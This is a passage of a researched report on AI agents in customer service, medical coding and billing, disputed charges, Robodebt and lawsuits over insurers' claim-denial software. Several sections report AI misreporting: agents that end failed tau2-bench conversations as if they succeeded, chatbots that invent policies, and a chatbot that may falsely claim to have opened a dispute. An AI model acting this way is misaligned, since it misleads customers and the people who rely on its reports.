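*CRMArena-Pro* (Huang, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark from Salesforce, which sells customer-management software. It tests agents on 4,280 queries about service, sales and price quotes in a Salesforce system filled with invented records. The success rate of the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was lower when it had to get the details through conversation than when the request arrived in one message. It fell from 54 to 35 percent on records of business customers and from 58 to 30 percent on consumer records. The paper's headline result, a fall from 58 to 35 percent, mixes the two groups by comparing the one-message figure for consumers with the conversation figure for businesses. In 9 of 20 failed conversations that the researchers read, the agent had not asked for everything it needed.

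The researchers also asked the agents for confidential information, such as another customer's phone number, internal sales metrics or unpublished pricing rules. Under the standard instructions, no model refused more than 3 percent of the time. When explicitly instructed to decline such requests, Gemini 2.5 Pro refused 24 percent of those sent as single messages, but its success on ordinary customer questions fell from 39 to 33 percent. The smaller GPT-4o mini refused 63 percent without doing worse on its other work, while the refusal rates of Meta's Llama models barely changed.

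The models tested date from 2025, and current ones may well refuse confidential requests more often. The agents in this test could search the whole database, so only the model's judgment protected other customers' records. A company can instead limit the search command to the account of the customer in the conversation, so that it matters much less whether the model recognises a confidential request.

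### What happened with real customers

The best field evidence concerns AI that advises human agents. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial at Taobao, Alibaba's shopping platform, in January and February 2024. Two of the six authors work for Alibaba. The company randomly gave a language-model assistant to about half of 5,940 human agents with less than a year in the job. The assistant drafted a diagnosis of the customer's problem and a proposed solution, which the agent could send, edit or ignore. The agents handled 2.56 million chats in four weeks.

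Access to the assistant cut the time needed to identify the problem by 8.2 percent, or about three seconds. It shortened the whole chat by 1.1 percent, or about six seconds in a conversation of nearly eight minutes. Agents with access used the suggestions in only about a fifth of their chats, and these averages include the rest, so the effect of using the suggestions is larger.

Customers rated the service 0.04 points higher on a five-point scale. But access had no detectable effect on the share who came back with the same problem within three days, which was 38 percent overall. One likely reason is that much of the work on a refund happens outside the conversation. Agents often need approval from the seller or another department, and a well-drafted opening message doesn't speed that up.

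The assistant helped weaker agents most. Among the top fifth of agents, ratings fell and more customers came back for further help. Ni and colleagues suspect that the tool disrupted how these agents handled several chats at once, because they took longer to return to each customer when they used it. Over-reliance on the AI is a less likely explanation, since the top agents used and trusted it less than others did.

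Ni and colleagues contrast their results with Brynjolfsson and colleagues' 2025 study of technical support for businesses. In that study, an assistant raised the number of problems resolved per hour, again mostly for less skilled agents, without changing service quality on average. The two results are compatible because an agent can close more cases in an hour while the share of customers whose problem is solved stays the same.

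Trials in which AI answers customers by itself are harder to interpret. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025) describes an experiment on an online retail platform in September and October 2023, with 44,614 consumers who had questions before buying. About two-thirds got a chatbot, and the rest got an automatic notice that customer service was unavailable. The experiment therefore compares a chatbot with no service, which is a useful comparison for small sellers, but it doesn't test whether a chatbot is as good as a person.

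The results of customer surveys depend heavily on who asks, when, and who replies. Alibaba's survey invites customers to rate the service from one to five after the chat ends. About 15 percent of chats get a rating, and before the trial began, 35 percent of those ratings were a one or a two. Customers who leave ratings may differ from those who don't, so the share of all customers who were unhappy could be higher or lower than 35 percent. New York's 71 percent figure for MyCity has the same limitation. The comparison between the two groups of agents in the trial is more trustworthy, because their customers were about equally likely to leave a rating.

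### Why high scores and public failures coexist

Failures make the news partly because agents handle so many requests. Taobao received about 400,000 requests for after-sales chats a day during the trial. An agent that handled 99 percent of them correctly would still mishandle 4,000 a day, and a single complaint with a screenshot can be enough for a news story.

The tests also don't check for the kind of error made in the well-known cases. Air Canada's chatbot and Cursor's "Sam" made false statements about rules but changed nothing in any account. Tau-bench checks the database and sometimes a required phrase, so an agent could invent a login policy mid-conversation, complete the requested change correctly, and get full marks.

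In a benchmark, the written policy is correct by definition. At a real company, the policy may be out of date, or nobody may have written the rule down, as seems to have happened at Cursor. An agent that follows an outdated refund policy perfectly will give every customer the same wrong answer. Benchmarks also tend to exclude requests that nobody at the company anticipated, because whoever writes a test task has to know the right outcome in advance.

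Companies may also miss their own failures, because they have to decide which cases count as resolved and the agent's closing message is a poor guide. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examines 9,876 tau2-bench runs by eight model families, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. Among failed runs, 45 percent in the airline domain and 47 percent in retail were "false successes", in which the agent ended the conversation as if it had done the job. These made up about one in ten of all airline and retail conversations. A company that relied on the closing messages would have put its success rate at about 88 percent instead of the true 78 percent. In telecom, only 3 percent of failures were false successes, perhaps because the customer there can see whether the phone works.

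Counting the chats that never reach a human agent is an even worse measure, because a company can improve that number by making human agents harder to reach. Alibaba's three-day measure is better than either, since it depends on what the customer does next. But it still counts a case as resolved when the customer gives up, disputes the charge with a bank, or discovers on the fourth day that the refund never arrived. The case of Melanie Warrick, the Cursor customer who gave up on the product, would have counted as resolved three days after her last message.

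## What goes wrong when software handles bills and disputed charges?

Few billing failures by language models have been documented. The large, proven failures involve simpler software. The main example is Australia's Robodebt scheme, which issued unlawful debt notices based on a formula that could be worked out by hand. But language models are spreading quickly in US medical billing, where hospitals and insurers disagree about whether bills have become more accurate or just higher.

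### From a visit to a bill

A medical charge goes through six steps, and a language model may now act in several of them.

1. **Record.** The doctor sees the patient and writes a note. An AI scribe can record the conversation and draft the note with a language model.
2. **Code.** A medical coder reads the note and assigns standard codes for the diagnosis and the service. Software already suggests codes, and newer tools can assign them without a coder.
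3. **Claim.** The doctor's office sends the codes to the insurer, usually without the note.
4. **Payment.** The insurer's software checks the codes. The insurer may pay, refuse, or replace a code with one that pays less, which is called downcoding.
5. **Bill.** The patient pays whatever share the insurance plan leaves.
6. **Dispute.** The patient or the doctor objects, and a chatbot may be the first to reply.

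The share of clinicians using AI for notes or coding rose from 21 percent in 2024 to 28 percent in 2026, according to a survey cited in *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2026) by GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress.

Small changes in a doctor's notes can change the price of a visit. Doctors bill most office visits by existing patients at one of five levels, coded 99211 to 99215. Since 2021 the level has depended on either the time spent or the difficulty of the doctor's decisions. Difficulty has three parts (the patient's problems, the data reviewed and the risk of the treatment), and a visit qualifies for a level if at least two of them reach it.

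Suppose a doctor renews a prescription for a patient with stable high blood pressure. The prescription counts as moderate risk, but one stable chronic illness is a low-level problem and there are no test results to review, so this is a level 3 visit. If the note also says that the doctor assessed the patient's stable diabetes, the two chronic illnesses together count as a moderate problem and the visit becomes level 4. The higher code is correct only if the doctor assessed the diabetes, not if the patient just mentioned it.

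Medicare, the US public insurance for older people, values services in relative value units and multiplies them by a dollar rate, about $32 in 2025. *AI Adoption and Productivity in Healthcare* (Aslim, Hoffmann and Yin, 2026) lists 1.30 units for the doctor's work in a level 3 visit and 2.80 in a level 5 visit. That part of the payment is therefore about $42 for level 3 and $91 for level 5.

### Can language models choose the right code?

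In the best-known test, from 2024, Soroush and colleagues gave general-purpose models descriptions of medical codes and asked for the codes. The study appeared in *NEJM AI*. GPT-4 did best, exactly matching 33.9 percent of US diagnosis codes (ICD-10-CM) and 49.8 percent of service codes (CPT), according to a summary in *AI integration in nephrology*. The wrong answers were often close in meaning to the right ones, but the models made up some of the codes.

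That test mostly measured whether a model had memorised a list of tens of thousands of codes, and a company can give the model the list. De Almeida, de Camargo and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models as Medical Codes Selectors*, used a search engine to find likely codes and then asked 33 models to choose among them. Of these, 28 scored above 0.8 on F1, which is 2PR/(P + R), where P is the share of the model's codes that are right and R is the share of the right codes that it found. The task was fairly easy, since the 437 clinical phrases, in Portuguese, were short and the set of codes, for primary care, was much smaller.

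Assigning diagnosis codes from whole notes is harder. *Training a Large Language Model for Medical Coding* (2026) reports that Llama 3-70B, an open model from 2024, scored 0.18 on exact diagnosis codes without special training and 0.70 after training on invented notes. It scored 0.86 on the broad category of the diagnosis, and 0.63 when it also had to locate the supporting evidence in the note. The test notes were also invented, so real ones would probably be harder, though newer models may do better.

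Companies are deploying medical coding software before better tests are available. Oracle has put into production a language-model system that assigns billing codes to patient visits, according to *Taming the Real-world Complexities in CPT E/M Coding with Large Language Models* (2025). GAO quotes another developer's claim of more than 95 percent accuracy across five hospitals, but warns that few independent studies exist. Human coders also make errors, at rates as high as 20 percent according to *Enhancing medical coding efficiency through domain-specific fine-tuned large language models*.

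An accuracy rate also doesn't show whether the errors raise or lower bills. If software codes a million visits and puts 5 percent of them one level too high, adding $10 to $40 to each of those bills, insurers and patients overpay by $0.5 million to $2 million. A human coder who makes more mistakes, half too high and half too low, might cost them almost nothing overall.

### Do AI scribes raise bills?

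Doctors who use AI scribes bill more, partly because they see more patients. Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues (2026), in *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity*, compared 698 physicians at UCSF Health in California who adopted a scribe with 867 who did not. Adopters billed 1.81 more relative value units (RVUs) a week, worth about $3,044 a year at Medicare rates. They also had 0.8 more visits a week, while RVUs per visit rose by only 0.04, so the extra visits probably explain most of the increase.

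Insurers did not deny claims more often when the physician used the scribe. This is weak evidence that the codes were right, because insurers usually see the codes without the note. The physicians also chose whether to use the scribe, so those who did may have differed in other ways.

Aslim and colleagues found a larger effect at a network of six hospitals, which gradually gave 1,868 physicians access to a scribe called Abridge. Billed work rose by about 35 units per physician a month. They report this as 21 percent of the earlier average of 226.8 units, but it is about 15 percent. Physicians had five or six more visits a month, and billed about three more at levels 4 and 5. Even if all six extra visits were billed at 2.80 units each, they would add only about 17 units, so much of the gain must come from something else, perhaps procedures or higher codes for visits that would have happened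 anyway.

The paper concludes that the higher codes reflect care that patients really received, because the scribe captures each visit more completely. That is plausible, but the paper does not report checking the codes against the recordings. Physicians left 80 to 90 percent of the scribe's text unchanged and accepted more of it with experience, which could mean that the notes were good or that physicians became less careful in checking them. Abridge gave the researchers administrative support.

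The Peterson Health Technology Institute, a US research group, has since concluded that AI scribes and billing tools are raising costs. *AI scribes, billing tools drive up healthcare costs* (Bruce, 2026) reports the institute's example of a health system that gained $1,004 per provider a month, about four times the UCSF figure.

Billing codes were already rising before AI scribes became common. *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing*, a study by the health-data company Trilliant Health, covers six health systems that adopted scribes. Between 2018 and 2024, the share of new-patient visits billed at the two highest levels rose by 13 to 20 percentage points. The study has no comparison group, and the coding rules changed in 2021, midway through the study period.

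When an AI scribe's notes lead to higher billing codes, the cause may be fuller records or inflated coding. Dai, Kvedar and Polsky (2025), in *Policy brief*, write that busy clinicians often omit longstanding conditions or understate how complex a decision was, so a more complete note can justify a higher code that was correct all along. They also point out that vendors now market scribes partly as a way to raise revenue. One vendor advertised that its product "drives revenue-cycle performance".

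Trilliant Health argues that fraud is unlikely because it would require a conspiracy between vendors or among physicians at unrelated health systems. But billing codes can be too high without anyone intending it. If a widely used AI scribe tends to list every condition the patient mentions, codes will rise wherever doctors sign its notes without removing the extra conditions.

Independent coders could settle much of this by coding a random sample of recorded visits and comparing the results with the bills. Dai and colleagues recommend such audits, though GAO notes that some tools don't keep the recordings. The University of Minnesota School of Public Health has announced a study of Medicare claims that should distinguish extra visits from higher codes, but claims alone can't show what happened during a visit.

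The best evidence for inflated billing codes comes from insurers, who have an obvious interest in the answer. It concerns hospital stays, where a secondary diagnosis can move a patient into a better-paid category. The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, which represents a large group of US insurers, estimates that rising coding intensity at hospitals cost its companies $942 million between 2023 and 2025. Digital Trends' *There's another reason to scoff at AI* describes the analysis, which found that the hospitals where coding intensity rose fastest coded more bowel operations as complex, but their rates of intensive care, transfusions and repeat operations, and their patients' length of stay, were similar or lower.

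According to Blue Cross Blue Shield Association's *New BCBSA Research Suggests AI in Hospital Billing is Leading to Higher Health Care Costs*, an earlier study by the association found that many patients whose claims listed anaemia after childbirth never received the usual treatments for it.

The American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet* (2026) attributes higher billing codes partly to changed coding rules and says that people still check the AI tools' suggestions. The association also points to older and sicker patients. Shawn Stack of HFMA, a body for healthcare finance staff, objected that the insurers had confused better documentation with aggressive coding. LaPointe (2026), in *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree*, reports that the companies that make the tools blame the billing system itself.

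If patients were sicker, hospitals would record more diagnoses, but they would probably also provide more treatment. Still, a hospital may now be recording real conditions that it used to leave off claims, such as a woman's mild anaemia that needs little care. The diagnosis would then be correct, but the bill would be higher for the same care, so both sides would be partly right. There is much weaker evidence that AI caused the rise in codes than that the rise occurred. The insurers' own estimate of $2.3 billion nationwide covers spending that "may be tied" to AI-enabled coding.

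### Automated downcoding

Insurers have responded to higher billing codes with software that lowers them. Cigna's policy R49 took effect on 1 October 2025 and covered the two highest levels of office visits and consultations. According to *Downcoding in the Oncology Practice* (Gordon, 2026), Cigna automatically lowered a code when its algorithm rated the visit below certain standards of complexity. No public information suggests that the algorithm is a language model.

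Software that uses only the claim can easily lower a correct billing code. A doctor may correctly bill level 4 for a 35-minute visit about a sore throat, because the time alone is enough. The claim shows the sore throat but not the 35 minutes, so a program that judges by diagnosis would lower the code. Indiana has barred insurers from lowering codes based on the diagnosis alone, according to the American Medical Association's *March 27, 2026* update.

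Cigna says its downcoding policy follows the American Medical Association's guidelines and affects only about 1 percent of the physicians in its network, according to ADA News' *Maryland orders Cigna to stop automatic downcoding* (2026). Doctors' groups say the policy overrides clinical judgment and leaves doctors to do the paperwork. Aetna has drawn similar complaints. A critical newsletter, Health Care Uncovered's *Aetna’s New Automatic Algorithm for Paying Doctors Less*, claims that Aetna's software lowers codes for emergency visits without anyone reading the medical records.

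Maryland's insurance regulator fined Cigna $80,000 on 13 March 2026 and ordered it to stop automatically reducing payments on claims in the state. The regulator held that Cigna must formally dispute a claim it doubts and ask for more documentation, according to Becker's ASC's *The payer moves quietly cutting reimbursements*. California's state medical association got several insurers' downcoding policies paused while regulators review them, according to AASM's *States challenge private insurer E/M downcoding*.

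Maryland found that Cigna broke state law on procedure, not how many of the lowered codes were wrong, and no public audit appears to have measured that. A low number of appeals would not show it either. Luke Gale, an editor at the trade publication HealthLeaders, reported the Texas Medical Association's complaint that Cigna had no electronic way for practices to send the supporting records, so they might have to fax them. If one level is worth $10 to $40, an office can win its appeal and still lose money on the staff time.

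### Disputes that a chatbot does not recognise

Customers who dispute a charge on a bank account or card can trigger legal duties for the bank or lender without knowing it. For a credit card, US federal law generally gives the customer 60 days from the first statement showing the error to send a written notice to the address the lender names. The lender must then acknowledge the notice within 30 days and resolve the dispute within two billing cycles. For debit cards and electronic transfers, a phone call can be enough. The bank then normally has ten business days to investigate, or longer if it credits the money in the meantime.

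A chatbot can prevent this process from starting. *Chatbots in consumer finance*, a 2023 report by the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, warned that some chatbots recognise a dispute only if the customer uses particular words. A chatbot that looks for "dispute" or "unauthorised" would miss "I never bought this", and the 60 days could run out before anyone opens a case. Even if the chatbot recognises the dispute, a credit card customer may still miss the deadline, because a chat message may not count as written notice.

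The CFPB quoted a customer whose bank promised over chat to open a dispute and credit the money within 48 hours. A week later there was no dispute on the account. A second chat agent confirmed this and made the same promise, but could not give a case number. Again, no dispute appeared. The complaint is unverified, and the "agents" may have been people following a script. Most bank chatbots at the time used fixed rules or keywords.

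In October 2024 the CFPB ordered Apple and Goldman Sachs to pay more than $89 million over failures with the Apple Card. It found that Apple had failed to forward tens of thousands of disputes to Goldman Sachs, the bank that issued the card. Many customers had reported a charge through Apple's messaging system but had not completed a second form. The case did not involve a chatbot, and there appears to be no comparable finding against a language-model chatbot so far.

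A language model should recognise "I never bought this" as a dispute far more reliably than a list of keywords can. Its characteristic failure is that it may tell the customer it has opened a dispute when it hasn't, like the benchmark agents that ended failed conversations as if they had succeeded. A bank can guard against this with an ordinary program that blocks any such message until the dispute system has issued a case number, which the customer can then quote if the case goes missing.

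### Damage scans on rental cars

In 2025 the car-rental company Hertz began using scanners made by UVeye at some US airports. Cameras photograph the car before and after the rental, and image-recognition software looks for new damage. The motoring site The Drive reported in June 2025 that Hertz had charged a customer $250 to repair a one-inch scuff on a wheel, plus $190 in fees.

Hertz offered the customer a small discount for paying within days. Its chatbot could not connect him to a person right away, and a reply through the website could take longer than the discount lasted. He complained about the size of the fees and the difficulty of discussing them with anyone before the offer expired. The report doesn't show that the software reported damage that wasn't there. The scanner is not a language model, and it is unclear whether the chatbot used one.

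### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme is the main earlier case of automated debt notices. From 2015 to 2019 the government used it to recover welfare payments it believed people should not have received. The software compared the income people had reported to the welfare agency every two weeks with the annual income in their tax records.

When the two did not match, the software could spread the annual figure evenly over the 26 fortnights of the year. Suppose Mia earns A$2,000 a fortnight from July to December, A$26,000 in all, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights. She correctly reports no income for that period. Averaging gives her an income of A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those in which she earned nothing. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar of income above A$100 (a simplified rule), the calculation is

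0.5 × (A$1,000 − A$100) × 13 = A$5,850.

Mia gets a notice for A$5,850, although she owes nothing.

Before Robodebt, an official usually investigated a mismatch, often by asking the employer for pay records. The scheme removed most of that work and left recipients to prove their earnings, sometimes from years before. If they did not reply or could not find their payslips, the software used the average. The government had examined about 20,000 mismatches a year under the old method, and by late 2016 it was sending up to 20,000 letters a week.

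In November 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that a debt based on averaging was not valid. When the court approved a class action settlement in 2021, it found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million of it. The government refunded the money, cancelled the remaining debts and paid A$112 million towards compensation and legal costs. In September 2025 it agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

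A Royal Commission, Australia's highest form of public inquiry, reported in July 2023 that Robodebt was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It found that government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, about the legality of averaging. From 2017, tribunal members ruled in individual appeals that an average could not prove a debt. The welfare agency did not challenge those rulings in court, and for more than two years it kept sending other people notices based on averages.

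## Have insurers' AI systems wrongly denied claims?

No court has yet found that insurers' AI systems wrongly denied claims. Three proposed class actions against US health insurers, all filed in 2023, are still under way, and the judges have so far ruled mainly on which legal claims can go forward. The two disputed systems, nH Predict (UnitedHealth and Humana) and PxDx (Cigna), are not known to use language models. The lawsuits are still relevant to language models because insurers are now adding them to the same work, and the central question is how closely a person must review a claim before signing a denial.

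### How nH Predict estimates a stay

Many older patients leave the hospital for a skilled nursing facility, where they get daily nursing or rehabilitation. If they belong to a Medicare Advantage plan, a private insurer pays for the stay under Medicare's rules and can stop paying when it decides they no longer qualify.

nH Predict comes from naviHealth, a company that UnitedHealth bought in 2020. As The Hospitalist summarises the plaintiffs' description, the tool takes the patient's diagnosis, age and living situation, compares them with a database of 6 million patients, and estimates the length of stay and a target discharge date. The formula is not public.

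Medicare covers a stay in a skilled nursing facility if the patient needs skilled care every day and, as a practical matter, can get it only there. An estimate based on similar patients cannot settle whether one person meets that rule. Suppose that 100 similar patients need 17 days on average, but 40 of them need longer. If the insurer stops paying for everyone on day 17, it wrongly denies care to those 40 people, even if the estimate of the average is excellent. Denials can therefore be wrong even when the tool is accurate, and a poor tool may do little harm if nobody relies on it.

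UnitedHealth says it doesn't use nH Predict to decide coverage. In its *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), UnitedHealth Group calls it a "care support tool" that helps patients and staff plan ahead. About 2,000 care coordinators, whom the company describes as mostly nurses and therapists, can approve care but cannot deny it. If a coordinator can't tell whether a stay is medically necessary, one of about 122 physician medical directors reviews the patient's records individually.

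The plaintiffs say that employees had to follow the tool's predictions and that the company disciplined or fired those who did not. The two accounts are partly compatible, because a physician may sign every denial while the predicted discharge date determines which patients' files reach the physician and when. The physician's formal authority doesn't show how much the prediction then influences the decision, which is a question of automation bias.

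### PxDx and the 1.2 seconds

Cigna runs PxDx (short for "procedure-to-diagnosis") only after treatment, so a denial leads to a bill rather than missed care. The software looks up the procedure in Cigna's coverage policy and checks whether the policy accepts the diagnosis on the claim. If it doesn't, the claim goes to a medical director, who can sign the denial.

Citing internal company documents, ProPublica reported in March 2023 that Cigna's doctors had denied over 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

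In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing in which each side sets out its case, Cigna says discovery will show that the 1.2-second figure is inaccurate. The company says a medical director looks at the procedure, diagnosis code, coverage policy and other basic information on the claim before deciding whether to approve the denial, a process the plaintiffs call rubber-stamping.

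Nobody can read a medical record in 1.2 seconds, but a denial made without reading it can still be correct if the policy excludes the test for that diagnosis. As with automated downcoding, errors arise when the code omits relevant facts. A patient might have bone pain and a history of vitamin D deficiency, and her doctor might order a vitamin D test but enter only the code for fatigue. The software would apply its rule correctly to that code, and someone would have to open the file to see that the test was justified.

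In its filing, Cigna points out that ProPublica itself described PxDx as a cheap way to "identify claims that it had a right to deny". Cigna may have had a right to deny most of the 300,000 claims. ProPublica's figures measure how fast the doctors worked, so they can't show how many of the claims Cigna had no right to deny.

### Three lawsuits

| Case | System | Claims still alive | Recent step |
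| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth (Minnesota) | nH Predict | Breach of contract and of the duty of good faith | UnitedHealth filed an amended answer, September 2026 |
| Barrows v. Humana (Kentucky) | nH Predict | Contract, good faith, unjust enrichment, fraud | Court let these claims proceed, August 2025 |
| Kisting-Leung v. Cigna (California) | PxDx | Breach of fiduciary duty, unfair competition | One of three remaining plaintiffs left, August 2026 |

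Gene Lokken was 91 when he fell in May 2022 and broke his leg and ankle. His family says he spent a month in a nursing facility before his doctor ordered physical therapy, and that two and a half weeks later the insurer said he could safely go home, although his therapist's notes still described weak and paralysed muscles. The insurer rejected his appeal. He stayed in the facility until he died a year later, and paid about $150,000. The family of Dale Tetzloff, a stroke patient, says his doctor had recommended 100 days, but UnitedHealthcare stopped paying after 20, which an appeal extended to 40. He paid about $70,000. No court has tested either family's allegations.

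On 13 February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the Lokken claims because the Medicare Act overrides state law on the subjects it regulates, including what insurers must cover. *Judge allows lawsuit over UnitedHealth Medicare Advantage AI denials to move forward*, published by Becker's Payer Issues, lists unjust enrichment, insurance bad faith and violations of several state statutes among the dismissed claims. Two contract claims survived because they depended on UnitedHealth's own documents, which told members that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. A court can decide whether the company kept that promise without interpreting Medicare's rules.

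UnitedHealth then tried to limit the initial exchange of evidence to the named plaintiffs' cases, but the court refused. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), issued on 9 March, requires the company to produce documents on how nH Predict works, what its developers hoped to gain from it, and whether they designed it to replace physicians' decisions. UnitedHealth must also produce training materials from 2017 onward, records of how it evaluated and paid its care coordinators, and projected savings from the naviHealth purchase. It does not have to produce the source code, the underlying data or the built-in medical guidelines.

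This limit may matter less to the plaintiffs than it seems, since their claim concerns how staff used the tool. But an outsider would need the data to measure nH Predict's accuracy. Chipman and Graham (2026), lawyers who defend insurers, draw on the order in *AI in insurance coverage decisions* to advise companies to make sure their actual procedures match any promise of clinician involvement.

UnitedHealth told the court that the plaintiffs' request rested on the "faulty premise" that nH Predict makes coverage determinations. The magistrate judge left that argument for later. She also cited a US Senate investigation from October 2024, which found that the company's denial rate for post-acute care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth, from 10.9 percent in 2020 to 22.7 percent in 2022. The rise fits the plaintiffs' theory, but 2020 is a poor baseline because insurers relaxed many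 of their approval requirements early in the pandemic. A higher denial rate could also mean that the insurer had been paying for stays that Medicare doesn't cover.

The plaintiffs now seek the extra premium that members paid for a plan in which they believed clinicians would decide claims. In their *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), they objected to UnitedHealth's late attempt to add a "filed-rate" defence, a rule that can stop courts from second-guessing prices that a company has filed with a regulator. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota allowed the defence in its *Scheduling Order* (2026) of 1 September and gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to name their experts. Georgetown Law, which tracks the case, lists UnitedHealth's amended answer on 4 September and a further scheduling order on 18 September.

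Humana faces similar allegations about the same tool. According to McKnight's, Humana called the allegations false and argued that the plaintiffs had to finish Medicare's four-step appeal process before suing. The plaintiffs answered that Humana makes the process impossible to finish. One of them, Sharon Merkley, says she received seven denials for the same care within 30 days, each after she won an appeal, and five more after a later hospital stay. The plaintiffs also say that Humana usually pays when a case reaches an administrative judge, so no case gets to the final stage.

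The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Kentucky's *Memorandum Opinion & Order* (2025) accepted this answer for the time being. At this stage a judge takes the plaintiffs' allegations as true and asks whether they would add up to a valid claim. On that basis the court excused the plaintiffs from finishing their appeals and let four claims proceed: contract, good faith, unjust enrichment and fraud. (One passage of the opinion says that Medicare law blocks the unjust enrichment claim, but the order at the end lets it go forward.)

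Abdulhussein Abbas, one of three named plaintiffs in the Cigna case, withdrew with his individual claims in August 2026. The *Stipulation of Dismissal of Plaintiff Abdulhussein Abbas* (2026), filed on 12 August, expressly leaves the claims of the other two, Samantha Dababneh and Randall Rentsch, and of the proposed class untouched. It mentions no payment or admission. Georgetown Law's list of filings shows an "order of dismissal" on 13 August, which could be mistaken for the end of the whole case. Dababneh is now the only named plaintiff with a claim under California's unfair competition law, because Rentsch has only the claim for breach of fiduciary duty.

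The main ruling in that case came on 31 March 2025. Three of the six original plaintiffs had to leave the case because PxDx had not processed their claims. The court also dismissed the direct claim for benefits because the plaintiffs could not point to plan terms that entitled them to the tests. It let them proceed with the argument that Cigna broke its duty to members by leaving to software a decision that the plan reserved for a doctor.

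When the judge rejected Cigna's reading of the plan, he or she assumed that the plaintiffs' facts were true, and Cigna can still contest those facts. Reed Smith, a law firm that advises health plans, gave its clients a fair warning but overstated the legal position when it wrote that this rejection meant the court "effectively ruled" on the merits. Cigna has handed over nearly 2.1 million pages, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). In that filing, both sides ask to set 29 October 2026 as the date for the plaintiffs' class certification brief. The case shares discovery with Snyder v. Cigna, a similar case in Connecticut.

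No court has decided whether nH Predict determines coverage, how long Cigna's doctors spend on a claim, or whether any of these plaintiffs can represent a class. The courts may never decide how many denials were wrong. The Kentucky court allowed the contract claims to proceed partly because the plaintiffs can prove them "without resort to the ultimate benefits decision". The outcome for Humana could therefore depend on whether it promised individual review and used software instead, regardless of whether the denials were medically correct.

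### Does nH Predict have a 90 percent error rate?

The plaintiffs in the Lokken case say the insurer's AI system wrongly denies claims, because 90 percent of the denials that patients appeal are reversed. They also say that only about 0.2 percent of policyholders appeal. The Humana plaintiffs give the same two figures, according to JD Supra. The 90 percent figure can't be an error rate for all denials, because it covers only those that this small group appealed.

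Suppose an insurer denies 100,000 claims. At those rates, 200 patients appeal and 180 of them win. If the appeal reviewers are always right, at least 180 denials were wrong. Nobody has examined the other 99,800, so the true share of wrong denials could be anywhere from 0.18 percent, if all of those were correct, to 99.98 percent, if all of them were wrong.

In general, if a is the share of denials that patients appeal and r is the share of appeals that succeed, the true share of wrong denials, w, satisfies

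a·r ≤ w ≤ a·r + (1 − a).

The range is wide because so few patients appeal. The 0.2 percent appeal rate is doubtful for these patients, since KFF found that Medicare Advantage members appealed about one in nine denied prior authorization requests in 2024. But even if a tenth of patients appealed and 90 percent of them won, the true share of wrongful denials could be anywhere from 9 to 99 percent.

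A reversal rate does become informative if one asks who appeals. To get a 90 percent reversal rate, wrongly denied patients must appeal 9(1 − w)/w times as often as correctly denied ones. (The total number of appeals cancels out.)

| True share of wrong denials | How much more often wrongly denied patients must appeal |
| --- | --- |
| 1% | 891 times |
| 13% | 60 times |
| 50% | 9 times |
| 90% | Equally often |

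A 1 percent error rate is therefore possible but hard to believe, because patients, many of them ill and unable to see the insurer's reasoning, would have to sort good cases from hopeless ones almost perfectly. It is still plausible that appealed denials are wrong much more often than unappealed ones, since people usually appeal when a doctor or relative tells them they have a strong case. But a man recovering from a stroke may be less able to appeal than someone who was ready to go home anyway, and then unappealed denials would be wrong more often than assumed in the table.

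This calculation also counts every reversal as the correction of a mistake, though some may not be. A patient may send in records that the first reviewer never saw, or may have become sicker since the denial. If Humana pays some claims just to end the case, as the plaintiffs allege, those reversals are weak evidence that the original denials were wrong.

Reversals are still a warning sign. UnitedHealth says a physician reviews every case before a denial. If so, a 90 percent reversal rate would mean that later reviewers disagreed with those physicians in nine out of ten appealed cases, and the insurer should find out why. Repeated denials after successful appeals, as Merkley describes, would be more worrying because the insurer would already know it had been wrong about that patient.

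Dinerstein (2026), in *The AIgorithm That Said No*, explains that reversal rates are not error rates. In a footnote, however, he compares the algorithm's "error rate" of 80 percent with an audit by the US health department's inspector general, which found that 13 percent of the prior authorization requests denied by Medicare Advantage insurers met Medicare's coverage rules. The auditors sampled denials whether or not anyone had appealed, so their figure is not comparable to a reversal rate. The sample also came from June 2019, a month before naviHealth began this work for UnitedHealth.

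### What happened to patients' stays

Dinerstein also describes a peer-reviewed study of the algorithm's effect on nursing-facility care. It found a 13 percent reduction in post-acute care, almost entirely because stays were shorter. Patients were about as likely as before to enter a facility. The share of stays longer than 30 days fell by 7.1 percentage points, or 56 percent, which implies a drop from roughly 12.7 to 5.6 percent. The reductions were larger at for-profit facilities, which earn more by keeping patients longer. Deaths and hospital readmissions did not rise, and the study's author concluded that the algorithm had cut care of relatively low value.

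This finding is the best argument for the insurers, and it has some force, because readmissions would probably have risen at least somewhat if thousands of patients had been sent home too early. But it also shows that the tool changed how long patients stayed, which is slightly at odds with the claim that it only helps people plan.

But neither outcome would measure much of the harm the plaintiffs allege. A patient can avoid readmission and still lose the chance to walk again, or depend on a daughter who has to give up her job. Lokken reportedly paid for his own stay in the facility. A patient in his position gets the care and may do no worse medically, but the family loses its savings. The legal test is whether the patient met Medicare's coverage rules, regardless of how the average patient fared without the extra days.

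### Language models in claims work

Executives at nearly every major US health insurer have told investors that using AI in coverage decisions will save money, according to Norman and Tahir of KFF Health News. A language model can do several jobs on a claim, and it can fail in different ways at each.

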